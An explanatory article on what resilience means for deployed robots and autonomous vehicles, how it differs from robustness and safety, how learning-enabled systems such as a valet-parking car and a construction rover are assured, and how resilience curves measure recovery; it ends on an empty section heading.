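# Resilience of deployed robots and autonomous systems, and how it is assured

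## What does resilience mean for a deployed robot?

A deployed robot or autonomous vehicle is resilient if it can keep working acceptably when disturbed and then recover any function it has lost. Delivery robots in hospitals, driverless taxis on public roads and drones over farmland all work among people who did not build them. Lenses get dirty, radio links drop, and no designer can list beforehand everything that will go wrong. In everyday use, resilience means springing back. The term reached systems engineering, the discipline of designing complex technical systems as wholes, only around 2006, according to *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK). Assurance means giving a regulator, a buyer or a bystander good grounds for believing that a machine is resilient.

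### One robot, one broken sensor

Suppose a robot that carries medicines and blood samples between hospital wards is halfway down a corridor when its lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light, stops working. The robot still has a camera, sensors that count wheel turns, and a bumper that cuts the motors on contact.

A *disturbance* is a change inside or outside the system that threatens its function, such as a wet floor, a lost radio signal or this broken sensor. A *fault* is a defect in a part, and a *failure* is the loss of a function that may result. Here the fault might be a corroded connector behind the lidar, and the failure might be the robot's inability to work out where it is. The connector could corrode for months without causing a failure, and it would never cause one if the camera took over the lidar's job immediately.

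*Reliability* measures only how rarely a failure happens. A robot whose lidar drops out once in 10,000 hours is more reliable than one whose lidar drops out every week. *Robustness* is the ability to keep working normally under a stated range of disturbances, without needing to recover. A robust robot may cope with glass doors, low sun and a few missing laser returns without changing its behaviour, but losing the whole lidar lies outside that range. *Safety* means that nobody gets hurt. *Resilience* is how much function remains after the lidar is lost, and how the rest is restored.

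A robot can be safe without being resilient, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital robot loses its lidar signal while carrying a blood sample to the laboratory. If it stops and waits for a technician until the next morning, it hurts nobody but fails to deliver the sample. If it continues at full speed, estimating its position from wheel turns, it may regain the signal at the next junction and deliver on time. It has then kept its function and recovered, but it was unsafe because it drove past patients on crutches without being able to detect them reliably.

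Most hospitals would want something in between. The robot slows to a crawl, follows the wall by camera to an alcove, restarts the lidar there, and then either resumes its trip or calls a porter. The crawl is a *degraded mode*, meaning operation with reduced function after a fault. The wall-following program is a *fallback*, a simpler and better-understood behaviour that takes over when the normal one is no longer trustworthy. A rule that the robot must stay half a metre from any person in every mode is a *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must not violate. A design is *fail-safe* if it ends in a safe state after a fault, as when the robot brakes and waits in an empty corridor. It is *fail-operational* if it keeps performing its function, like a six-rotor drone that keeps flying after one motor stops.

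Choosing between crawling and stopping requires distinguishing a tolerable loss from a dangerous one as it happens. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026) argue in *RobResilience* that security tools for robots detect attacks well but cannot determine at runtime whether the damaged robot is still within safe bounds. They implemented a framework for this check on a simulated PR2, a two-armed research robot, with mitigation strategies that start when resilience is lost.

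### The systems-engineering definition

The International Council on Systems Engineering's working group on resilient systems defines resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity", according to Brtis and colleagues. ISO/IEC 9837, the international standard on systems resilience concepts, uses almost the same wording. Its first edition came out in June 2026. Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) is the Danish adoption, dated 29 June, and BSI's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026) is the British one, dated 30 June. They supersede the September 2024 draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), though the draft's explanations are still useful. The standard covers concepts, on which other documents can build.

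A note to the definition allows what is "required" of a system under adversity to differ from what is required on a normal day. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the lidar breaks, what the hospital robot must still do without it. The robot might have to deliver within an hour instead of ten minutes, or only get out of the way and report its position. Until the hospital has decided this, calling the robot resilient means very little.

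"Adversity" is deliberately wide. It takes in anything that could degrade the capability, from inside or outside the system, malicious or accidental, expected or not. Against it the SEBoK article and the standard set the same three fundamental objectives:

- Avoid adversity, which means reducing exposure to it. The hospital replaces each lidar before it wears out and keeps the robots away from the steam outside the kitchen.
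- Withstand adversity, which means resisting loss of capability under stress. A second lidar does this.
- Recover from adversity, which means replenishing lost capability. The robot restarts the sensor, or a technician swaps it. Recovery can be partial, and it can also leave the system better than before.

Of the three objectives, avoiding adversity is the contested one. Brtis and colleagues note that some practitioners limit resilience to what a system does after it meets adversity, while the working group wants to include preparation. According to the 2024 draft, resilience first meant rebounding, then came to include withstanding stress, and only recently avoidance. The concept is now so broad that almost any sound engineering decision fits somewhere in the framework. Below the three objectives, the published text defines 14 "means objectives", such as anticipation and graceful degradation,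 and below those, 44 techniques, including redundancy, deception and virtualization.

For a machine already in service, a narrower definition of resilience is more useful: the ability to keep functioning under disturbance and to recover lost function. Avoiding disturbances is then a matter for design and maintenance. The two need separate evidence. For example, ten years of records showing that lidars seldom break are no evidence of what the robot does when one breaks.

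Some of the techniques fit robots fairly well. "Fail soft" means shutting functions down gradually and in order of priority, so that a robot slows down before it loses obstacle detection. "Protective recovery" means restoring an element without causing an unacceptable loss in the process. A robot arm lacks this protection if, after a restart, it swings back to its home position through the space where a nurse is now standing.

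The draft also compares resilience with dependability, the ability to perform as and when required, and concludes that all resilient systems are dependable but some dependable systems are not resilient. The second claim is clearly right, since a machine may perform well for years only because nothing severe has happened to it. The first looks too strong, because a robot that breaks down and recovers every day is arguably resilient, yet few hospitals would call it dependable.

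### Why robustness runs out

Building robots to withstand more disturbance places two heavy demands on designers, according to *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of teams of cooperating robots. Designers need a model of what will go wrong, usually with a bound on its size, such as a maximum amount of wheel slip or sensor noise, or at most two broken robots. They also need over-provision, which is spare capacity that the operator pays for even if the disturbance never comes. Outside the modelled range, performance may collapse. The survey cites Doyle and collaborators, who argue that pushing for maximum robustness creates fragility somewhere else. In a linear feedback loop, for example, reducing the error in one range of frequencies increases it in another.

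The survey formalizes the argument using f for the robots' performance, x for their decisions, and φ for the quantities that describe the disturbance, such as the mean and spread of sensor noise.

- A pre-operative method takes φ as given and chooses x to maximise f(x | φ). A team designed to withstand five adversaries behaves the same way whether it meets five or none.
- An intra-operative method maximises f(x, φ) over both, revising φ during the mission. Taken literally, the formula would let the robots pick whichever disturbance suited them best. The sense is that they update their picture of the disturbance while they act.
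- A post-operative method goes back over past runs and looks for the φ that will serve better next time.

By definition, no pre-operative method can address a disturbance outside the robots' model, because any disturbance in the model counts as expected. In practice, a sturdy fixed design will sometimes survive a shock that nobody modelled, and an adaptive one will sometimes adapt badly. Still, nobody can promise in advance that a design will survive such a shock.

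Robustness research mostly measures efficiency, or how much performance drops under disturbance. Prorok and colleagues care more about whether the system still performs its function at all. This condition can be written as f(x, φ) ≥ f₀, where f₀ is the lowest performance that still counts as working. The hospital robot that arrives forty minutes late has lost most of its efficiency but kept its function. In their definition, a resilient system typically reconfigures, adapts or grows to keep performance at or above f₀, whereas a robust one keeps its structure.

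The suggestion that only networks of agents may be able to achieve resilience, because their members can cover for each other, seems too narrow for judging deployed machines. A single robot that navigates by camera after losing its lidar has also reorganised itself. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) applies the word to individual robots as well as to groups, and builds resilience out of robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) likewise treats robustness as one of four dimensions of resilience. The usage will probably never settle, but keeping the two words apart is useful because they call for different tests. A robustness test varies the conditions and checks that performance doesn't change, while a resilience test breaks something and checks which functions remain and which return.

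### Woods's four concepts

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who helped to found the field of resilience engineering, sorted the competing usages in 2015. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, found four ideas under the one label:

- Rebound is recovery from trauma and return to equilibrium. The lidar restarts and the robot resumes its round.
- Robustness, which some writers simply call resilience, is the ability to absorb a wider range of well-modelled disruptions.
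- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its boundaries. An evacuation fills the corridors with beds, and the robots, which have no program for this, can still hand their loads to porters and clear the way.
- Sustained adaptability is the capacity to go on adapting as conditions change over years, through a new hospital wing, a new sensor supplier and a software update every month. Woods ties it to how the whole network around the machine is organised.

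He cares most about the third. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes resilience as the opposite of brittleness, the rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its limits. Every system has such limits because its resources are finite. The quantity to watch is saturation, or how much of the capacity to respond is already in use. For example, if one operator helps stuck robots by radio, the service looks fine with two calls waiting, and for a minute or so with ten, but the operator has no capacity left for an eleventh. Woods calls the resulting breakdown decompensation, in which disturbances cascade faster than the responses to them. Systems also break down when groups work at cross-purposes or keep relying on an outdated model of the world.

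In his plenary lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods said that automated systems are more brittle by design than their owners realise, and fail less often than they might because people nearby fill the gaps. A nurse who nudges a stuck robot free every afternoon makes it more resilient in a way that appears in no specification. If the hospital cuts staff on that ward, the robot will perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Much of Woods's evidence comes from case studies of organisations, especially emergency departments, so his claim that the pattern holds for adaptive systems at every scale goes beyond those cases. But a hospital can easily check how much its own robot depends on hidden help by counting how often staff free it.

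The four concepts can also conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives an example from electricity supply: composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make rebound harder. A hospital would face the same trade-off with a sealed, armoured lidar.

### Designing ahead, reacting, and reaching a goal

Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, divide resilience into two kinds. Resilience by design is what engineers build in beforehand to handle a large set of quantifiable perturbations. Resilience by reaction is what the system does at runtime to recover from a failure. Perturbations include natural failures of hardware and software, malicious attacks and unexpected inputs. The resulting failure can be hard, such as a crash, or soft, such as a missed deadline. They acknowledge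 that the division is loose, because engineers also have to design the reaction. For example, adding a second lidar to a robot is resilience by design, and switching to a camera when lidar fails is resilience by reaction, but the switch works only if an engineer has mounted a camera with a good enough view.

Reaction can be simple. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails to turn a door handle. The robot should notice that the task is not going to plan, then retry the same motion, vary its grasp, or abandon the mission and do something else.

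Many definitions of resilience assume a steady output, such as a voltage or a flow of traffic, that dips and then recovers. Jennifer Leaf, a roboticist at Oregon State University, points out that many robots have no such output. Her example in *Resilience in Robotic Collectives* is a group of robots that pollinate a field. The pollination rate rises and falls as the flowers bloom and fade, even when all is well. A departure from the baseline may be a sign of progress, so returning to the earlier state would be the wrong aim. Leaf proposes judging resilience by the probability that the system reaches its goal state before a deadline, despite the disturbance. To be resilient, an agent must still be able to observe enough of the world, have enough control over its own movement, and compute a solution with the resources it has left.

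*Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) calls the two cases maintenance-type and achievement-type goals. A drone that hovers as a radio relay has a maintenance-type goal. The hospital robot carrying a blood sample has an achievement-type goal, and for that trip a full return to normal speed is worthless if the sample has already spoiled. Over a year, the hospital also wants the robot to keep up a steady number of deliveries per day, which is a maintenance-type goal, so one robot can need both definitions.

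### What changes when the machine is physical

Many resilience techniques are familiar from computing, where recovery often means returning to a previous stable state, which Brtis and colleagues list as "backward recovery". A web server does this when it restarts from a saved copy. A robot that has knocked over a drip stand can restore its software the same way, but the stand will still be on the floor. The robot needs forward recovery, which leads to a new state from which it can work. Retrying is also riskier for a robot, because a third attempt at a door handle may break the handle, whereas a failed web request takes only milliseconds.

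Limited energy also constrains recovery. Prorok and colleagues observe that researchers most often express a robot's constraints as energy budgets, and that the hard part is discovering new constraints during operation. A drone with four minutes of charge has at most four minutes to recover, and a damaged battery cell may cut that to two without warning.

Switching a robot off does not always make it safe. ISO/IEC 9837 includes the idea of a neutral state, in which it is acceptable to change nothing while people decide what to do. The hospital robot has one as long as it has not stopped across a fire door. A drone in flight has none, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway faces a different danger. Automated vehicles therefore need a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that the vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. This is usually a stop in a suitable place,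 such as the hard shoulder. Some vehicles can also ask for *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle still drives itself. For instance, the person might confirm that the car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled lorry.

A robot's failure can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the patient in the corridor who did not order the delivery. When an office computer system fails, by contrast, the loss falls mostly on those who chose to use it. One event can affect many bystanders through a *common-cause failure*, which disables several parts of a robot, or many robots in a fleet, at once. For example, a faulty software update can halt fifty robots, and steam can blind two identical lidars on the same robot. The lidar example shows why a spare of the same kind may add little protection.

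Few people would accept all this on the manufacturer's word, so engineers have to back it with evidence, which is called assurance. If the hospital robot recognises people and doors with a neural network trained on images, it is a *learning-enabled autonomous system* (LEAS), one with functions, such as perception or planning, learned from data. Engineers can't tell from the network's code how it will behave in smoke, so they may add a *runtime monitor*, software that checks during operation whether the system still meets a specification or is still in conditions like those of its tests. One such monitor could raise an alarm when the camera images look unlike any in the test set. If the alarm makes the robot switch controllers, the design is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor hands control from an untrusted controller to a verified fallback before the system crosses a safety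 limit. In the corridor, a simple braking program would take over from the learned planner before the robot came within half a metre of a patient. Engineers can test the handover by *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose, for example by cutting the lidar's power, in simulation or on the real robot. The results then go into an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. For this robot, the claim might be that after losing its lidar in any corridor of this hospital, it reaches an alcove within two minutes without touching anyone.

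## What did the 2023 work on learning-enabled autonomous systems say about resilience?

Around 2023, research on assuring learning-enabled autonomous systems (LEAS) covered safety much more than resilience. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts the available techniques by the stage of a project at which engineers can use them. Ellis and Fiondella, of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, and Wigness, of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote it for acquisition professionals, who buy such systems for a government and must plan the tests and explain the risks to their leaders. They posted the paper on 30 December 2022, but the newest dated works in its bibliography are from 2021, so it describes the field roughly as it stood then.

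### The V-model and its phases

The V-model represents an engineering project as a letter V. Going down the left arm, engineers turn users' needs into requirements, then into designs for the whole system and each part. They build the parts at the bottom. Going up the right arm, they assemble the parts, test each level against the requirements or design at the same height on the left, and hand the system over for use. For example, if a hospital requires its delivery robot to reach an alcove within two minutes of losing its lidar, engineers should test this on the right arm by disconnecting the lidar and timing the robot.

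Ellis and colleagues took their version of the V model from MITRE, a US non-profit that advises government on engineering, and grouped its stages into three phases: development (design and integration), acquisition (test and evaluation) and sustainment (handover, operation and maintenance). They used the model only for sorting and didn't recommend running a project that way. They considered only modular vehicles, in which separate programs handle perception, planning and control, because a person can tell what each program is responsible for.

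In its discussion of development, the 2023 work lists methods that make a system safer while it learns. Uncertainty estimation measures how far to trust each prediction. Cost-sensitive learning penalises some mistakes more than others, since a car that stops unnecessarily usually does less harm than one that fails to detect a pedestrian. The list also includes formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model of the system meets a specification. Their guarantees are strong, but many hold only for a static environment, and a proof for a robot in one building may not apply in another.

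Acquisition covers standards, software testing, automatic generation of test cases, and metrics for machine learning. A system with a camera cannot be tested exhaustively, because a colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 different values. Test generators therefore search for the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail. Some of the metrics are weak. Later studies found neuron coverage, the percentage of a network's neurons that a test set activates, to be insufficient, although it had first seemed a useful counterpart to the coverage figures of ordinary software.

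Sustainment has only two entries, runtime monitoring and resilience engineering. Ellis and colleagues conclude from the number of references in each section that most research has gone into development, and that acquisition and sustainment need more of it. Reference counts are a rough measure of research effort because they also depend on where the surveyors looked.

### Five sentences on resilience

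The one-paragraph entry on resilience engineering defines its techniques as those that seek to build systems "which remain operational subject to faults and disturbances". These techniques quantify the effect of degraded performance and predict measures such as the expected time until recovery. For learning-enabled autonomous systems, the relevant disturbances include a sensor's measurement limits, dust or debris on the sensor, and deliberate attacks on the learned software.

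Ellis and colleagues list "resilience monitoring" next to runtime monitoring, and it adds a response to the monitor's check. The system detects that its performance has dropped and then adapts. Their example is a vehicle that switches from perception-based navigation to odometry, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion, such as its wheel turns.

This is a realistic fallback, but it needs limits because odometry errors build up with distance. Anyone using the example would have to decide how far and how fast the robot may travel this way, and what will still detect people in the meantime. The paper gives no such figures. It surveys and classifies other people's techniques without setting a resilience threshold, test or pass mark.

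Ellis and colleagues also report that there was "little technical research" on bringing resilience techniques into LEAS. They cite a 2020 review of autonomous transport for this, and name the taxonomy by Prorok and colleagues as a first step for teams of robots. The finding is probably fair for work that uses the word resilience, but related work existed under other names. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, from 2021, deals with vehicles whose actuators, the parts that produce movement, degrade or fail. Langford's 2022 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, is devoted to the subject.

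### FOCETA's valet-parking car

FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy) was a European Union project that ended in October 2023. *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a conference held that month, describes the project's method as a two-phase cycle. Engineers design the system and test it virtually, then deploy and operate it, and use what they learn there in the next round of design.

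Runtime monitors work in both phases, together with enforcers, which override any action that would break a requirement written in formal logic. According to CORDIS's *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy*, the European Commission's record of the project, the teams used the same formal specifications throughout. They used each specification first to make a vague requirement precise, then to judge whether a simulated test passed, and finally as the monitor's standard in operation.

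The best-documented case is a self-parking car that Esen and Liao developed at DENSO, a car parts maker, and described in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023). The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a parking bay. In the test scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one may hide the other, who then steps into the car's path.

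Esen and Liao first fix the conditions under which the system must work. The lanes must be at least three metres wide for one-way traffic and free of snow and ice, and the car may drive forwards at no more than 2.8 metres per second, about 10 km/h. The emergency brake must deliver at least 7 metres per second squared, which stops the car from top speed in 0.4 seconds and a little under 0.6 metres, not counting the time needed to detect the pedestrian. They can therefore treat a standstill as the safe state.

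The weak point is the object detector, a neural network that finds people and cars in camera images. Esen and Liao retrained it on simulated images with a penalty for predictions that fail to enclose the whole pedestrian. Compared with the usual training for accuracy, this gave a similar number of accurate predictions and far fewer unsafe ones. Even so, no training set contains everything that may turn up in a car park, so they added a monitor called FuzzOD. It works in steps:

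1. A separate program estimates depth and motion from the images.
2. FuzzOD compares these estimates with the detector's list of objects.
3. It converts any disagreement into a level of risk, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.
4. If the risk rises, it signals a safety shield, the enforcer in this design, which stops the car.

The team then placed an unknown object, such as an animal, in the simulated car park. The detector usually missed it because the training data contained no animals. FuzzOD detected a rising risk, and the shield stopped the car. Engineers can then collect images of animals and retrain the detector so that the next version of the product recognises them.

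The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation in which the path planner received the true positions of obstacles and only the emergency braking depended on the detector. FuzzOD also relies on visual cues, so a dirty lens might mislead both it and the detector. Testing with an unfamiliar animal doesn't check for this kind of common-cause failure.

The case is a limited example of resilience. The car's immediate response is fail-safe, because it stops, but engineers make the lasting repair offline. Stopping is also enough to meet the main requirement. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which reuses the valet-parking system, still states that requirement as a ban on colliding with pedestrians unless the car's velocity is zero. A car that stops behind a plastic bag and stays there meets the requirement even though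 it blocks the lane.

Repairing a component by retraining it also creates assurance work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes this problem in the same parking system. Whenever engineers update a component such as the detector, somebody has to rebuild the assurance case, which would otherwise still describe the old version. Gathering the evidence is harder when different organisations supplied the components. The proposed remedy is software that helps to maintain the case automatically.

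FOCETA also had a medical case, a controller for a pump that delivers anaesthetic. CORDIS records that the teams tested it on a hardware bench and used runtime monitors to detect abnormal situations. *Digital Twin for the Formal Analysis of a Depth of Anesthesia* describes a similar arrangement, with a virtual patient, a controller that sets the flow of the drug propofol, and a monitor. One difficulty is that the readings of how deeply the patient is anaesthetised are noisy. A pump that halted at every doubtful reading could let the patient wake during surgery, so this controller, unlike the parking car, needs the resilience to keep working with imperfect information.

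### MoDALAS and the dust cloud

*MoDALAS* (Model-Driven Assurance for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems), by Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), gives a robot options other than stopping. Langford and colleagues first presented the framework at a conference in October 2021, and the journal article of March 2023 added a way to loosen requirements. Their starting point is that retraining has limits. A detector trained on thousands of dusty images still can't find a person behind a cloud too thick to see through, so the robot has to recognise the situation and behave more carefully.

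Before the robot goes into service, developers write its goals as a tree, with safe navigation at the top and checkable requirements at the bottom, such as a minimum distance from objects. They give each goal a formula that uses current sensor values to compute whether the robot is meeting it. They also list events that threaten a goal, called obstacles, and what the robot should do about each.

A tool called Enlil then exposes the object detector to simulated bad weather and records the detector's recall, the share of the objects present that it finds. Enlil uses these results to train a second neural network, called the behaviour oracle, to predict from a camera image how badly the conditions will affect the detector. In the example, the detector counts as little affected if its recall drops by less than 5 per cent, degraded if it drops by 5 to 10 per cent, and compromised if it drops by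 10 per cent or more. The mapping paper lacks thresholds of this kind, but these apply to only one component, and developers have to choose new ones for each application.

In operation, the oracle receives the same images as the detector, and its prediction enters the goal tree like an ordinary sensor reading. If the robot is no longer meeting its goals, the software searches a stored list of tactics for one that fits the problem and translates it into settings for that robot. It must also find a safe moment for the change, because halting a rover during a fast turn could be worse than the original problem.

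Langford and colleagues built a prototype on a one-fifth scale rover, 1.1 metres long and fitted with stereo cameras, and worked through scenarios from a construction site. In one, a dump truck raises dust as the rover approaches a worker. The oracle predicts that the detector will be degraded, so the rover slows down and keeps farther from everything around it. When the dust settles, it returns to its earlier speed and distance. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras. The oracle rates the detector as compromised, and the rover stops until the glare has gone, then resumes.

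This is much closer to resilience than the parking car's response. The rover keeps some of its function in the dust, and in both scenarios it regains full function without an engineer. The evidence is still limited. Covid-19 restrictions prevented a full-scale experiment at the construction site, and the scenarios are worked demonstrations, which can show that the sequence of steps makes sense but not how often it would succeed.

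A deeper problem is that the oracle learns only from conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Langford and colleagues call these "known unknowns", because people can describe what fog looks like without knowing what it will do to a detector. The prototype covered rain, dust and lens flare. The oracle is itself a neural network, so in conditions outside its training, such as steam or a cracked lens, it may fail to predict a problem. FuzzOD has some advantage here because it looks for disagreement between two sources and needs no description of the cause. However, its alarm gives the car little information about which response would be best, and in the parking case the car always stops.

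The third scenario is about loosening requirements. Suppose the rover must have a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals to be sure of its brakes. Read strictly, any small deviation violates the goal and triggers a mitigation such as calling a human supervisor. Langford and colleagues instead give each reading a score between 0 and 1. The friction score falls in a straight line from 1 at 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, and the pressure score falls to 0 at 14 kilopascals above or below the target. The overall score is the lower of the two:

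score = min(friction score, pressure score)

The rover keeps working if the result is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in this example. The friction score was 0.799 and the pressure score was 0.95, giving a result of 0.799, so the rover kept working.

That avoids stopping for sensor noise. But a threshold of 0.5 also accepts a friction reading just above 1.75 newtons, and the goal is to have enough power to brake before a collision. Langford and colleagues intend the method for requirements that may lapse temporarily so that the system can protect more critical ones, so braking seems an odd example. Loosening the requirement does no harm if the strict figure included a generous margin, but an engineer would have to demonstrate that margin separately.

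### The 2021 proposal for assuring resilience itself

FOCETA and MoDALAS both assure safety or requirements in general. Campean, Kabir and colleagues had already proposed a model specifically for resilience in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2021). They argued that engineers had made good progress in assuring the safety of autonomous systems but had no comparable way to assure resilience across the software and the physical machine together.

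Campean and colleagues give the example of a family that buys an autonomous car to take the children to school. The parents want to know that the car will drive safely this morning. They also want the children to arrive on time, without alarming noises or manoeuvres, for the whole school year. The method therefore begins with the mission, breaks it into tasks such as passing a level crossing, and works out which of the car's functions each task requires. The assurance covers only the missions and tasks that the designers considered.

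When the car enters service, it issues "digital resilience assurance certificates". Each certificate would state what the car can do on this mission, given its present condition, expected wear and expected surroundings. During operation, software monitors these factors, updates the certificates and warns the users if the assurance no longer holds. It can also trigger a fail-safe routine or change how the car is controlled. The designers then use the results for the next upgrade.

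FOCETA put much of this loop into practice by alternating between design and operation. MoDALAS also breaks down goals and continuously checks the rover against them, though its goals and tactics stay fixed once the rover starts up. Neither case study pays much attention to the machine's own ageing. The problems they consider, such as animals, dust and glare, mostly come from outside the machine, and the rover's tyre pressure is the main exception. Campean and colleagues observed that learned components largely deal with uncertainty outside the vehicle and cope less well with the decline of its sensors and mechanical parts.

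Campean and colleagues also raised a problem that the two later case studies do not resolve. The body of a car may last for decades while its sensors and software go out of date much sooner. An update can connect systems that separate teams designed to be independent, such as braking and propulsion, and create new ways to fail. A certificate that assumed those systems were independent would then be wrong. The proposal describes how monitoring might detect such links, but it is purely conceptual, and Campean and colleagues left the certificates and any validation by case study to further work. It offers a more complete idea of resilience than MoDALAS but much less evidence.

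### Is sustainment the right place for resilience?

A buyer who plans by Ellis and colleagues' map considers resilience only once the robot is in service, after its designers have made many of the decisions that matter. Odometry needs wheel sensors, and camera navigation needs a camera with a clear view and a computer with spare capacity. Redundancy, one of the ingredients of resilience in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, is expensive to add late. A hospital can install new software overnight, but to add a second lidar to fifty robots it would have to change the casings and wiring and repeat some of the safety tests.

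Ellis and colleagues sort techniques by where they fit, so they can reasonably place resilience monitors in the operation phase, when the monitors run. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that a learned component might be evaluated by its ability to fail gracefully and recover from faults, and they want evidence from every phase to support the assurance case. But they wrote for buyers, and the placement is misleading as a guide to when buyers should start asking about resilience.

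*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* starts earlier, with safeguards that engineers build into the design. Campean and colleagues reject the sharp division between design time and run time because upgrades keep reopening the design. The V-model also supports an earlier start, since every test on the right arm needs a requirement on the left. Without a resilience requirement, the buyer has no resilience test to run before accepting the robot, and the monitor has no agreed level of function to check afterwards.

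More recent frameworks address the gap in both design and operation. *Resilience-By-Design* (Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu, 2025) calls for a change of approach in connected autonomous vehicles, derives a definition of resilience from standards, and identifies where designers of mobility systems need to act. The RobResilience framework of Imrell and colleagues covers operation and includes a runtime check on damaged robots. A hospital would need both frameworks, and both would have to use the same minimum level of function.

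## How can resilience be measured?

Once a hospital has set a minimum level of function, it needs to measure how far and for how long a disturbance pushes a robot below it. The usual method comes from research on infrastructure such as power grids. Analysts plot performance over time, from the disturbance to the end of the recovery, as a resilience curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Bruneau and collaborators, who in 2003 calculated the loss of resilience as the area of the "resilience triangle", the dip in the curve below normal performance.

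*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" rather than "resilience curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance. A robot's curve may look excellent after a fault only because the fault was mild.

### Two robots and one hour

Dividing the area under the disturbed curve by the area under the normal one gives a single score:

score = work done during the disturbance ÷ work expected without it

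*Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove, 2023) describes this ratio as the basis of most attempts to measure how well a system withstands cyberattacks. The ratio also works for hospital robots. Suppose two robots each normally make 10 deliveries an hour, and each develops a fault at minute 0.

- Robot A drops to 4 deliveries an hour for 20 minutes, climbs steadily to 9 an hour over the next 10 minutes, and stays there. It makes 1.33 deliveries in the slow period, 1.08 during the climb and 4.5 in the last half hour, which is about 6.9 in total. Its score is 0.69.
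- Robot B stops for 15 minutes and then works normally. It makes 7.5 deliveries and scores 0.75.

The ratio measures deliveries but not harm. Robot B has the higher score, and would still have it if it had spent its 15 minutes parked across a fire door. Robot A's score would also be the same if it had made some of its 6.9 deliveries by driving past patients it could no longer detect.

The result also depends on how long the measurement lasts. Over 20 minutes, robot A scores 0.40 and robot B scores 0.25, because robot B has worked for only five of those minutes. Over ten hours, if robot A never gets back above 9 an hour, it scores 0.88 and robot B scores 0.98. A manufacturer who chooses the period after seeing the data can therefore often choose which robot scores higher.

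Evaluators must also choose which quantity to plot. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) describes a simulated military system in which one attack cut computer performance by 50 per cent but had no significant effect on the mission, as measured by quantities such as the number of flights flown. A curve of computer performance would therefore show a serious loss where a curve of flights would show almost none. For the hospital, deliveries are probably a better choice than the robot's speed or the health of its lidar.

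Analysts can keep more of the information in the curve by reporting several numbers. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which deals with disruptions to metro services, sorts the usual measures into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. Robot A never falls below 40 per cent of its normal delivery rate, while robot B falls to zero. Robot B returns to normal after 15 minutes, but robot A doesn't recover fully within the hour. The integral, or the area lost, is 3.1 deliveries for robot A and 2.5 for robot B. While robot A is recovering, its delivery rate rises each minute by half a delivery per hour. A ward that needs a small but steady supply of urgent medicines might reasonably prefer robot A, despite its lower score.

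Even a complete curve records only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that analysts need several curves from different disturbances to learn about a system's general capacity to cope. For example, Robot B's quick recovery from a lidar fault is weak evidence of how well it would cope with a flat tyre.

### What the curve leaves out

Weisman and colleagues object that the area ratio reveals little about the processes that produce the curve. They model a vehicle under attack by malicious software, with defences on board that try to restore it. With F for current function, N for normal function, m for the strength of the damage and r for the strength of the repair, their equation is:

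dF/dt = r(N − F) − mF

Repair restores missing function at a rate r, and damage removes remaining function at a rate m. If both rates stay constant, function settles at r/(r + m) of normal and approaches that level at a rate of r + m. For example, a vehicle with repair of 0.4 per minute and damage of 0.1 per minute settles at 80 per cent. Doubling both rates leaves that level unchanged, but the vehicle reaches it twice as fast. The final level and the speed together should therefore show how much of a good result came from strong defences and how much from a weak attack.

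Estimating the two strengths from real data is harder. Weisman and colleagues generated ten simulated runs of 60 observations each, averaged them and fitted their model to the result. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the estimates were far from the values used to generate the data. One damage parameter had a true value of 0.00675 and an estimate of 0.5227. Different combinations of damage and repair can produce nearly the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show that the analyst has found the right cause.

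### Recovering in time and staying recovered

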